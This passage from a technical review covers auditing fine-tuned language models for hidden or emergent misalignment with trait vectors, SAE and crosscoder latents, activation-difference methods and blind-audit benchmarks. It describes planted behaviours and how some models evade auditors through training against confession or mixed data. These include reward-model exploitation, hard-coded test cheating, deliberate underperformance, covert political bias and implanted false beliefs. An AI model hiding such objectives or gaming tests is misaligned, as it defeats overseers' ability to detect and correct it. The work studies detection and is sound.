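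Once somebody has found the toxic persona latent, an auditor can use it much like a trait vector, taking one reading from each new model along a labelled direction. The experiment therefore shows how the two methods can be combined. The auditor uses the dictionary to find traits, then monitors them with little compute. The sarcasm latents are the best example, because few people would have put sarcasm on a list of dangerous traits, whereas the villainous behaviour was already known.

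Wang and colleagues add that their case was relatively easy because the misbehaviour was obvious and frequent. The training data was also so narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

### A direction from good and bad answers

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment without a dictionary. They took a misaligned model's answers, separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones, and subtracted the average activations:

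v = mean h′(misaligned answers) − mean h′(aligned answers)

This method resembles the trait-vector recipe, except that the contrast comes from the fine-tuned model's own behaviour instead of from instructions. It therefore avoids the difficulty of getting a safety-trained model to write "evil" answers. But it requires a model that is already misaligned and someone who can recognise its bad answers, so it can't discover a trait that nobody has noticed.

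According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from the activations of many different misaligned models made them better behaved. The usual way to remove a direction v of length 1 is to subtract the activation's projection onto it:

h ← h − (h · v)v

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of vector, built from unsafe and safe answers to medical questions. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer open model, steering produced far more unsafe answers at a middle layer than at early or late ones.

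Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different datasets gave similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. If that held generally, an auditor could extract the direction from one misaligned model and use it to check every other fine-tune of the same original. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on a wider range of training data. They suspected that the similarity depended on format, because the datasets in question all consisted of requests for advice. They therefore included insecure code, and also rewrote other datasets as programming tasks with the same content:

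| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

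The "unpopular tastes" are answers that express, for example, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Fine-tuning on such answers can also cause emergent misalignment. In OLMo, a shift along the medical-advice direction would barely change the projection onto the insecure-code direction, so an auditor who checked only the second direction might conclude that nothing was wrong. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misalignment rose significantly.

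They conclude that no general misalignment direction transfers across all such models. However, the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o rose in both the insecure-code model and the advice models, which complicates this conclusion. The conflicting results could come from differences in the models or in the methods. Directions built by contrasting answers also pick up topic and style, which could hide a component that the fine-tunes share. A dictionary might separate that component out. Wang and colleagues found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual overall pattern of latents, which is consistent with the fine-tunes sharing only part of the change.

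*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found a shared component without using a misaligned model. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical replies preceded by one of two descriptions of the speaker, either dangerously reckless or cautious. Because the replies were the same, the difference in activations reflected only the description. In four subject areas, including code, these differences lay largely in the same few dimensions. Removing those dimensions throughout a fine-tune that normally caused misalignment reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random dimensions had no effect. Adding the dimensions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers.

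An auditor could have listed "reckless" as a trait before anyone discovered emergent misalignment, so this result is further evidence that projection can detect it. But the result comes from a single model, and removing the dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the dimensions may encode more than broad misalignment.

### Sorting through the latents in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the dictionary search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned fine-tune with an aligned fine-tune on the same subject, instead of with the original model. This cancels out many changes specific to medicine, law or computer security, but it requires an aligned counterpart to the model under audit, which most auditors won't have.

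Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment. Many responded to the structure of a conversation or to particular words. The researchers read the labels and picked about 30 latents per model that seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, for a total of 126. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering. A latent's rank did not predict how well it worked for steering.

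The strongest latent was in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and fired on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" character. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the most misaligned fine-tune of that model. The latent closely resembles the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, so the original finding does not seem to depend on one company's model or one SAE.

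Choosing latents by their labels could miss a harmful one with an innocent label. To test the labels, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 latents each, drawn at random from the same top 200. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, these latents produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the latents chosen by label. Harmful latents with innocent labels therefore seem to be uncommon, at least for this kind of misbehaviour. The latents behind a subtler change, such as a habit of promising refunds, might not have such revealing labels.

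An auditor should also look at the latents that weakened during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues ranked only those that strengthened, but Vetter and colleagues found that misaligned training also weakened latents for refusals, safety guidance and empathy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strengthening one such latent, for safety and consent warnings, reduced misaligned answers from 20.7 to 2.5 per cent. In Gemma 2, strengthening another, for polite expressions of uncertainty, reduced them from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent.

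Another of their experiments shows how a latent could cause a false alarm. For each of 23 latents that could induce misalignment, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the latent most strongly. The latent's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight it rose enough to enter the top 200. But fine-tuning on human-written documents of this kind did not reliably cause misalignment. When they repeated the experiment with three of the latents and tidied-up documents, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that answered incoherently about a third of the time. A rise in a latent that *can* cause misalignment is therefore a reason to test the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour has changed.

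### What happens when training blocks the latents

If a few latents really control misalignment, preventing them from rising during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found 20 latents with a search much like the one on GPT-4o, then added a penalty to the training loss. For a latent associated with misalignment, the penalty is the average over the training text of

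λ · ReLU(f′(x) − f(x))²

where f(x) is the latent's strength in the original model and f′(x) its strength in the model being trained. The penalty is zero unless the latent rises above its original level. For latents that misalignment weakens, the sign of the difference is reversed.

The researchers chose the 20 latents using a model trained on bad financial advice, then used them to constrain training in six subjects. With λ = 13,000, misalignment on a separate set of questions fell by 93 per cent on average. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and the models remained almost as good at the narrow task of giving bad advice. Blocking random latents, or those that had risen most, worked much less well or not at all, which supports the use of steering to select latents.

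These results are for one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To test whether layers after the blocked one had learned to work around it, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. When they replaced the relapsed model's activations at the blocked layer with the original model's at each generated token, the misalignment disappeared. A harmful signal was evidently still passing through that layer, along directions that the 20 latents did not cover.

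An auditor who monitored only those latents could have declared the relapsed model safe. When the researchers searched the full dictionary again, they found other latents at the same layer that could cause misalignment, and blocking both groups kept the misalignment rate lower. A short list of latents from an earlier audit therefore cannot replace a new comparison, especially if the developer has used that list in training. The risk should be smaller with ordinary fine-tuning, which does not train a model to avoid particular latents.

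### Forecasting broad change from narrow change

An auditor might be able to estimate how far a trait has spread without looking inside the model. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, then measured how often they did so in others. They found an approximate rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions should give them to about 16 per cent of questions in the other subject. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the other should rise to about 34 per cent.

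For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and families mostly followed the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training usually moved a model along that line. To test this pattern, the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent for unsafe answers, but some were far off. For example, when the models trained on advice about extreme sports, the slope for unsafe medical answers was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four.

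Sycophancy spread almost completely, with rates in other subjects close to the rate in the training subject. If the customer-service model behaved the same way, an auditor who found it flattering 30 per cent of customers could expect a rate of roughly 30 per cent in other subjects. But the rule has to be calibrated for each trait and pair of subjects, so auditors can use it only for traits that somebody has already named and measured.

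When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the last three layers in the same experiments, the models could still learn to give unsafe medical advice, though this behavior spread less to other subjects. An audit at the middle layer would miss this change, because a trait vector or SAE there would give the same reading on a fixed text before and after fine-tuning.

Activations in the original model can also help to predict where misalignment will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Li et al., 2026) measured the distance between each of 822 prompts and the centre of the training data in the original model's activation space. The nearer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model tended to behave on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The paper grouped prompts at similar distances and reported the best layer for each model, so the relationship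 for a single prompt is probably weaker. Still, an auditor can use distance to choose texts before any misbehaviour has come to light. For the customer-service model, questions that resemble complaints and refund requests should come before questions about ruling the world.

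## Tests across many narrowly fine-tuned models

The latents behind emergent misalignment had obvious labels and dramatic effects, which made them a fairly easy target. An open-ended method should also find other kinds of change. Kassem and colleagues tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms in March 2026. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, from October 2025, introduces a method that needs no dictionary and tests it on 33. Both studies used the same four kinds of organism:

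- *False facts.* The model trains on 40,000 synthetic documents built around a false claim. One set recommends baking cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Another reports that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it.
- *Hidden words.* The model learns a guessing game in which it hints at a word, such as "gold", without saying it.
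- *A subliminal preference.* The model trains only on lists of numbers, yet comes to love cats.
- *Bad advice.* The model trains on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and becomes broadly misaligned.

### The Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues examined the three difference latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted the organism as recovered if steering with a latent had the expected effect and the examples that activated the latent most strongly fitted what the model had learned. For comparison, they trained two plain BatchTopK crosscoders, labelled 200 and 400 after their limits on active latents, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents, the design Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed.

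| What the organism learned | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact about Kansas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts about cakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word "gold" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Love of cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

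The number of organisms that BatchTopK-200 recovered is uncertain, because Kassem and colleagues name five in one section of their paper but count four in another.

The Delta-Crosscoder's lead over the designated-shared design comes from four organisms, and three of those are Llama models trained on bad advice. Those three were probably hard for the older design for the same reason. Even if the four organisms were independent and the two designs equally good, the Delta-Crosscoder would come out ahead on all four by chance about one time in 16. The result is promising, but ten organisms are too few to show how large the advantage is.

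### What steering did to each organism

In each false-fact model, a single latent explained most of the change. When the researchers added the Kansas latent, the fine-tuned model brought up the amendment's supposed approval in response to prompts unrelated to abortion. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it said they do after the researchers added the cake latent.

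Two latents stood out in the hidden-word model, but steering with either one did not make it say "gold". One made the model more cautious and more likely to refuse. The other made it talk in riddles and hints, even though nobody had mentioned a game. The word "gold" appeared in this second latent's strongest examples, among clues about precious metals and wedding rings. An auditor who only steered with the latent would have found that the model was playing a game, but not what the secret word was.

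The bad-advice models also had two prominent latents each. Adding one of them produced misaligned answers in the original model as well as the fine-tuned one. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but this effect was weaker than that of adding it to the original model. The effects didn't always match the training subject. In models trained on bad medical advice, steering often led to risky financial suggestions instead.

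The other latent controlled refusals. Increasing it made the models refuse harmless requests, and decreasing it made them comply with harmful ones. An open-ended method is useful here because the training data consisted of bad advice, so an auditor might not have thought to check refusals.

The cat-loving model gave the weakest results. On open prompts, steering had small and inconsistent effects. When the researchers subtracted the latent and asked the fine-tuned model directly for its favourite animal, it said it had none. Adding the latent to the original model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Kassem and colleagues count this model as recovered, which seems generous. An auditor who didn't already know the trait would have had a latent that fired on cat words and strings of numbers, and might not have guessed that the model had acquired a preference.

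By default, the researchers included each organism's own fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when they had it. This may partly explain why a latent fired on number sequences like those that created the preference. A developer auditing its own model would have this data, but an outside auditor often wouldn't.

Kassem and colleagues repeated the experiment for emergent misalignment and the Kansas organism without fine-tuning data, and found latents with similar effects. They didn't repeat it for the cat organism, where it would have been most informative. In the original Kansas experiment, subtracting the latent suppressed the false claim. Without the fine-tuning data, the crosscoder still found a latent that could induce the claim, but subtracting it didn't stop the fine-tuned model from making the claim.

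### False alarms and the null test

Kassem and colleagues report "40% false positives" for the designated-shared crosscoder and none for the Delta-Crosscoder. They define a false positive as an organism for which the method found no relevant latent, which is usually called a miss. The older design therefore missed four organisms out of ten. These figures don't measure how often either method flagged a latent unrelated to the behaviour.

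In most organisms, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect on the behaviour. This suggests that about two thirds of the latents examined in those organisms were false alarms in the usual sense. That matters little when there are only three latents to check, but it would matter more in a commercial fine-tune, where an auditor might need to examine hundreds.

The researchers also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its delta loss rewards the dictionary for finding differences, so training could have produced false ones, but it did not. The relative decoder norms of the difference latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering test.

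A real fine-tune produced a larger difference than the null test. In the experiment without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of "52.5", presumably a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their usual results. A value of 0.525 means that one model's decoder vector is about 11 per cent longer than the other's, compared with at most about 3 per cent in the null test. Minder and colleagues' cut-off for chat-specific latents required one vector to be five times as long as the other, so this latent would have fallen far below it.

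The Delta-Crosscoder's best latents may therefore be only slightly more prominent in the fine-tuned model than in the original. They stand out because nearly all the other latents are closer to 0.5. An auditor would need to know how far an ordinary, harmless fine-tune spreads these values before treating 0.525 as a warning.

### How close the latents are to trait vectors

Kassem and colleagues tested whether a dictionary latent for villainous behaviour points in the same direction as the "evil" vector that an auditor would build in advance. They studied one organism, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice. They built an "evil" vector using the method of Chen and colleagues, and compared known persona directions with every latent in the crosscoder.

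The latent that best controlled misalignment was also the most similar to the persona directions. Its cosine similarity was 0.171 with the "toxic persona" direction and 0.175 with the "refusal persona" direction. The paper compares these values with earlier work, in which the closest latents reached about 0.4.

These values are low but probably not accidental. The model has 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 1/√3584, or 0.017. Real directions in a model aren't random, and the researchers picked the highest value among thousands of latents, but a value ten times the random baseline is still hard to attribute to chance. Chance is also less likely because the same latent ranked first in two different tests, one based on steering and the other on similarity to a trait.

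Even so, most of the latent's direction lies outside the trait vector, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the latent's squared length (0.171 squared is 0.029). If fine-tuning moved the model 10 units along this latent, the projection onto the toxic persona vector would be 1.7. An auditor might notice that reading if harmless fine-tunes usually produced much smaller ones, but would badly underestimate the movement. Removing the trait vector from the activations would also leave nearly all of the latent's direction in place.

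Kassem and colleagues suggest that their small dictionary merged several kinds of misbehaviour into one latent, whereas the larger dictionaries in earlier work had separate latents for particular personas. This is plausible, since the latent's strongest examples include sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency speculation. The trait vector could also be part of the reason. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that "evil" vectors built from different kinds of prompt had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, so there is no reason to expect a latent to match one of them exactly.

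It is harder to explain why a latent that produces harmful answers should resemble a refusal direction at least as much as a toxic one. Perhaps the latent and the refusal direction both partly represent the presence of a harmful request, which can lead to either a harmful answer or a refusal. If so, an auditor couldn't tell from a rise in the projection whether the model had become more dangerous or more cautious. One model organism is too few to settle this, but the measurement suggests that trait vectors and a dictionary can detect the same change while describing it along quite different directions.

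### Reading a shift without a dictionary

An auditor can also try to interpret the activation shift directly, without a list of traits or a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* calls its version of this the Activation Difference Lens. The method averages the difference between the models' activations over 10,000 ordinary texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. This gives five vectors, which the researchers translate into words in two main ways.

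One is Patchscope, a technique that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a series of unrelated words:

man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?

The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever comes last. The researchers replace the model's activation at the question mark with the shift, scaled up or down. The pattern now leads the model to "repeat" the shift, so its most likely next words give a clue to what the shift represents. For the cat-loving model, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

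The example words and the scale can both distort the result, so the researchers used three sets of example words and kept only the predictions shared by all three. They also tried 30 scales and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words. At the best of the five token positions, between 20 and 80 per cent of the words in the final lists of 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the organism and model.

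The other way is steering, in which the researchers add the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes, exaggerating the effects of fine-tuning. They find the greatest strength at which at least eight in ten answers are still coherent, then give the model 20 everyday requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee" and the cake model began describing a scientific-sounding baking method.

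### What an agent could work out

To test whether this evidence was enough to identify the fine-tuning, the researchers gave it to an agent, a GPT-5-based language model that could choose its own questions. The agent received the word lists and, for each request, one steered and one ordinary answer. It could then send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another agent received only ordinary answers but could send up to 50 prompts. A grading model, given the true purpose, scored each description from 1 to 5.

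The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that doesn't reason at length before answering:

| Agent | Evidence | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Lens | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Lens | 0 | 94% | 39% |
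| GPT-5 Chat | Chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With the lens and five prompts, the GPT-5 agent found the broad objective for 30 of the 33 organisms. Even without questioning the models, it did much better than the chat-only agent did with 50 prompts. The chat-only agent did best on hidden words, because those models openly play their guessing game. Oddly, the weaker GPT-5 Chat scored higher with the lens than GPT-5 did. The difference may be partly noise, since GPT-5 Chat's scores come from a single run and GPT-5's are averages over five runs.

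A grade of 2 does not require much, however. For a bad-advice model, an agent could earn it by saying that the training concerned medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. With the lens alone, the GPT-5 agent reliably recognised misaligned data or strange behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models. For a false-fact model, naming the rough topic was enough for a 2. One agent earned a 3 for describing the cake model's training as technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms.

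The developer of the customer-service model already knows that it was trained on customer service. An agent that reported only this would earn a 2 under the same scheme but tell the developer nothing new. To be useful, it would have to report the promised refunds, which is closer to the standard for a 4. The GPT-5 agent met the standard for a 4 on fewer than a third of the organisms.

### Comparing the lens with the Delta-Crosscoder

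Kassem and colleagues compared the two methods on the same scale from 1 to 5. A grading model, GPT-5.2, was given the five strongest examples for a latent, one answer steered strongly towards it and one steered strongly away. It had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from these alone. This method and the lens scored similarly on bad advice and false facts. Both got full marks on the hidden word, and the lens scored higher on the love of cats.

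The comparison suggests that a few examples and steered answers can be about as informative as an agent's investigation. It can't show which method is better, for several reasons:

- The researchers took the lens's scores from the earlier paper and used its best reported result for each task. They didn't run both methods under the same conditions.
- The lens agent could question the models, while GPT-5.2 could not.
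- The lens assumes no access to the fine-tuning data. The Delta-Crosscoder's training text included that data by default, so a latent's strongest examples might have come directly from it.
- GPT-5.2 received a latent that the researchers had already identified as the relevant one. An auditor would first have to find it.

The first of these favours the lens, the second puts the Delta-Crosscoder at a disadvantage, and the other two favour the Delta-Crosscoder. Nobody can tell from the published scores how far these effects cancel out. In a conference abstract, Kassem and colleagues described their method as "substantially outperforming baselines". In the full paper, they claim this only over other dictionary methods and say their method matches the lens.

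They list not needing an agent as an advantage of their method, but they had to train a new dictionary on about 200 million tokens for each organism. To compute its shifts, the lens needs activations from 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 tokens, about 1/4,000 as many, although Patchscope, steering and the agent add some work. For a first look at a narrow fine-tune, the lens probably takes less computing. A dictionary may still be worth the extra computing if the auditor wants to separate several changes, since the lens averages them together.

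### The constant bias that narrow training leaves

Surprisingly, the lens works even though it uses only the first five tokens of web texts that have nothing to do with cakes or cats. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* attributes this result to overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can predict them better by representing baking all the time, and training doesn't discourage it from doing so on other texts.

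To test this explanation, the researchers removed the bias from three models that had learned false facts. With u for the shift scaled to length 1, they replaced each of the fine-tuned model's activations h′ with

h′ − ((h′ − h) · u)u

where h is the original model's activation on the same text. This restores the original value along the direction of the shift and leaves everything else alone. For example, if the shift lies along the first of two dimensions, and the activations are (2, 3) in the original and (6, 4) in the fine-tuned model, the result is (2, 4).

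All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the bias had been helping them there. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect from overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse at predicting web text, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

In a much harder test of the bias, the researchers took two models that had learned five false facts and compared them with versions from before chat training, so the shift also included everything the models had learned about being an assistant. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. The shift showed the effects of training on 40,000 documents about one subject more clearly than the effects of all the chat training.

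A constant bias makes a change easier to find with any of the methods. The projection onto a trait vector that overlaps with the bias will shift on every text, so averaging doesn't dilute the shift as it would for a model that misbehaves only with angry customers. Training also favors a dictionary that learns the bias, because leaving it out can add much more to the reconstruction error than leaving out a rare behavior. In the earlier example, leaving out refund promises, which fired rarely but strongly, added 0.025 to the error. Leaving out a bias with a strength of only 0.5 on every token would add 1 × 0.5² = 0.25, ten times as much.

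### What happens when the training data is mixed

If the bias comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding as few as 4,000 weakened the bias considerably. With 40,000 added, no agent averaged more than 2 for any model tested.

The false beliefs didn't always weaken to the same extent. The researchers measured them with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test that made the model choose between a true account and a false one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added texts removed the bias quickly but also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of their belief, so they kept much of what they had learned while the evidence of it faded, which makes them harder to audit.

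Adding ordinary conversations to the bad-advice models' training data similarly weakened the bias, but the models remained misaligned. The subject of the bad advice affected the level of misalignment far more than the mixing did. In this case, enough of the bias remained for an agent using the lens to do better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts.

Some methods might still detect a change after mixing. The lens relies on the change affecting unrelated text, so its performance drops most when that effect disappears. A dictionary or trait vector might still reveal a false belief about Kansas on texts about Kansas. The Delta-Crosscoder trains partly on the models' own answers, which might help it detect such a change. Repeating its tests on organisms trained with mixed data would show how much of its success depended on the constant bias.

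Ordinary chat training left little or no readable bias. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, the lens generally produced no more relevant words than the models' ordinary activations did. The one clear exception was a list for Qwen3 1.7B with seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", that the grading model rated as relevant to chat.

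The tests also covered three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret biomedical, food, or remote-sensing images. This training was narrower than chat training but more varied than the synthetic documents, and it left only a faint bias. An agent that only read the lens results could sometimes identify the subject, and did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The lens agent did worse when it was also allowed five prompts. It could send the models only text, so it tended to describe an imaginary picture and ask both models to describe it back, and they gave much the same answers.

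## Blind audits and comparisons with simple baselines

The agent that used the Activation Difference Lens did not know in advance what each model had learned, so its test was a blind audit. Blind audits are the closest experimental stand-in for an unanticipated change, because the planted behaviour is not on the investigator's list of traits. The models in that test were not trained to hide what they had learned. Other blind audits are harder because researchers also trained the models to deny it.

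### Auditing games with human teams

"Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (Marks et al., March 2025) describes an experiment of this kind, called an auditing game. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. For example, if a reward model wrongly favours recipes with chocolate, the trained model adds chocolate. Teams of researchers then had to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) adds that the game involved 52 such reward-model biases and that some teams spent tens of researcher-hours without succeeding. Teams differ in skill as well as in tools, so a result from four of them can't show how much an SAE or any other single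 tool helped.

The auditors did worse in a later game. Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave them five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless.

People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. An agent can start fresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over hundreds of runs.

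### The AuditBench models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for such comparisons. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

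The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-distilled models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic-document models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not confess or KTO, which also penalises confessions. The 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two methods of discouraging confession gave 56 models in total.

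The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under audit and, in 12 of the 13 configurations, had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any was right. Each combination of model and configuration had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
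|---|---|
| Text completion, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to activations. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. The second has it write what the user might say next. The third, prefilling, supplies the first words of its answer. For each tool, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

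These rates are generous in one respect, since a human auditor who offered ten theories about the customer-service model would leave the developer with at least nine to rule out. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Where access to activations helped

AuditBench included five tools that use activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, a "logit lens" that converts activations in a middle layer into likely next words, and an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe activations. On models trained on synthetic documents, with supervised training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding transcript-distilled models, they left the rate at about 34 per cent. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it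 by three or four percentage points.

The SAE gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, although it helped a great deal with one behaviour. A model trained on synthetic documents had learned to be sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so it didn't need the SAE to find this behaviour.

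How a model had learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on synthetic documents and given supervised training against confession, but in only 22.2 per cent on models distilled from transcripts and trained with KTO. On the transcript-distilled models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The customer-service model learned from conversations, so it has more in common with these models.

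### Evidence that did not lead to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' output directly, by asking a language model whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Although plain text completion was useful, the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The agent also wasted prefilling by supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

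A tool with misleading output could be worse than no tool. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. In runs where the agent read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with ordinary chat. In half of the runs with summaries, it tested theories taken from them, such as a desire for self-preservation.

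The third difficulty was thinking of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed directly relevant latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also missed the right explanation when the evidence was in plain English. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent took this for sycophancy.

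Dictionary diffing has the same weakness, because someone still has to infer from a latent about refunds that the model is breaking company policy. A stronger agent or a person who knows the policy might do this better than Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What AuditBench left untested

AuditBench tested neither method in its full form. It used a public SAE for the original Llama model and applied it only to activations from the model under audit. For 50 fixed prompts, the tool listed the 50 strongest latents at each token. Many of these would presumably fire just as strongly in the original model, and subtracting the original's activations would have removed them. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a language model to discard latents about syntax and groups of latents with no common theme. The poor result is therefore evidence against using an SAE on a single model, but much weaker evidence about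 comparing two models.

The researchers used trait vectors only for steering. Besides honesty, they tried four personas (pirate, cartoonishly evil, Shakespearean and paranoid) on a development set of 12 models, but dropped the personas because they revealed less than the other vectors. They did not project any model's shift onto a trait vector. A standard list of traits would have covered only some of the 14 behaviours. Flattery and deferring to mistaken users are close to sycophancy, and a hallucination vector might have detected invented citations. A standard list would be unlikely to include a secret preference for Russia or a tendency to defend the dignity of inanimate objects.

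### A better honesty vector

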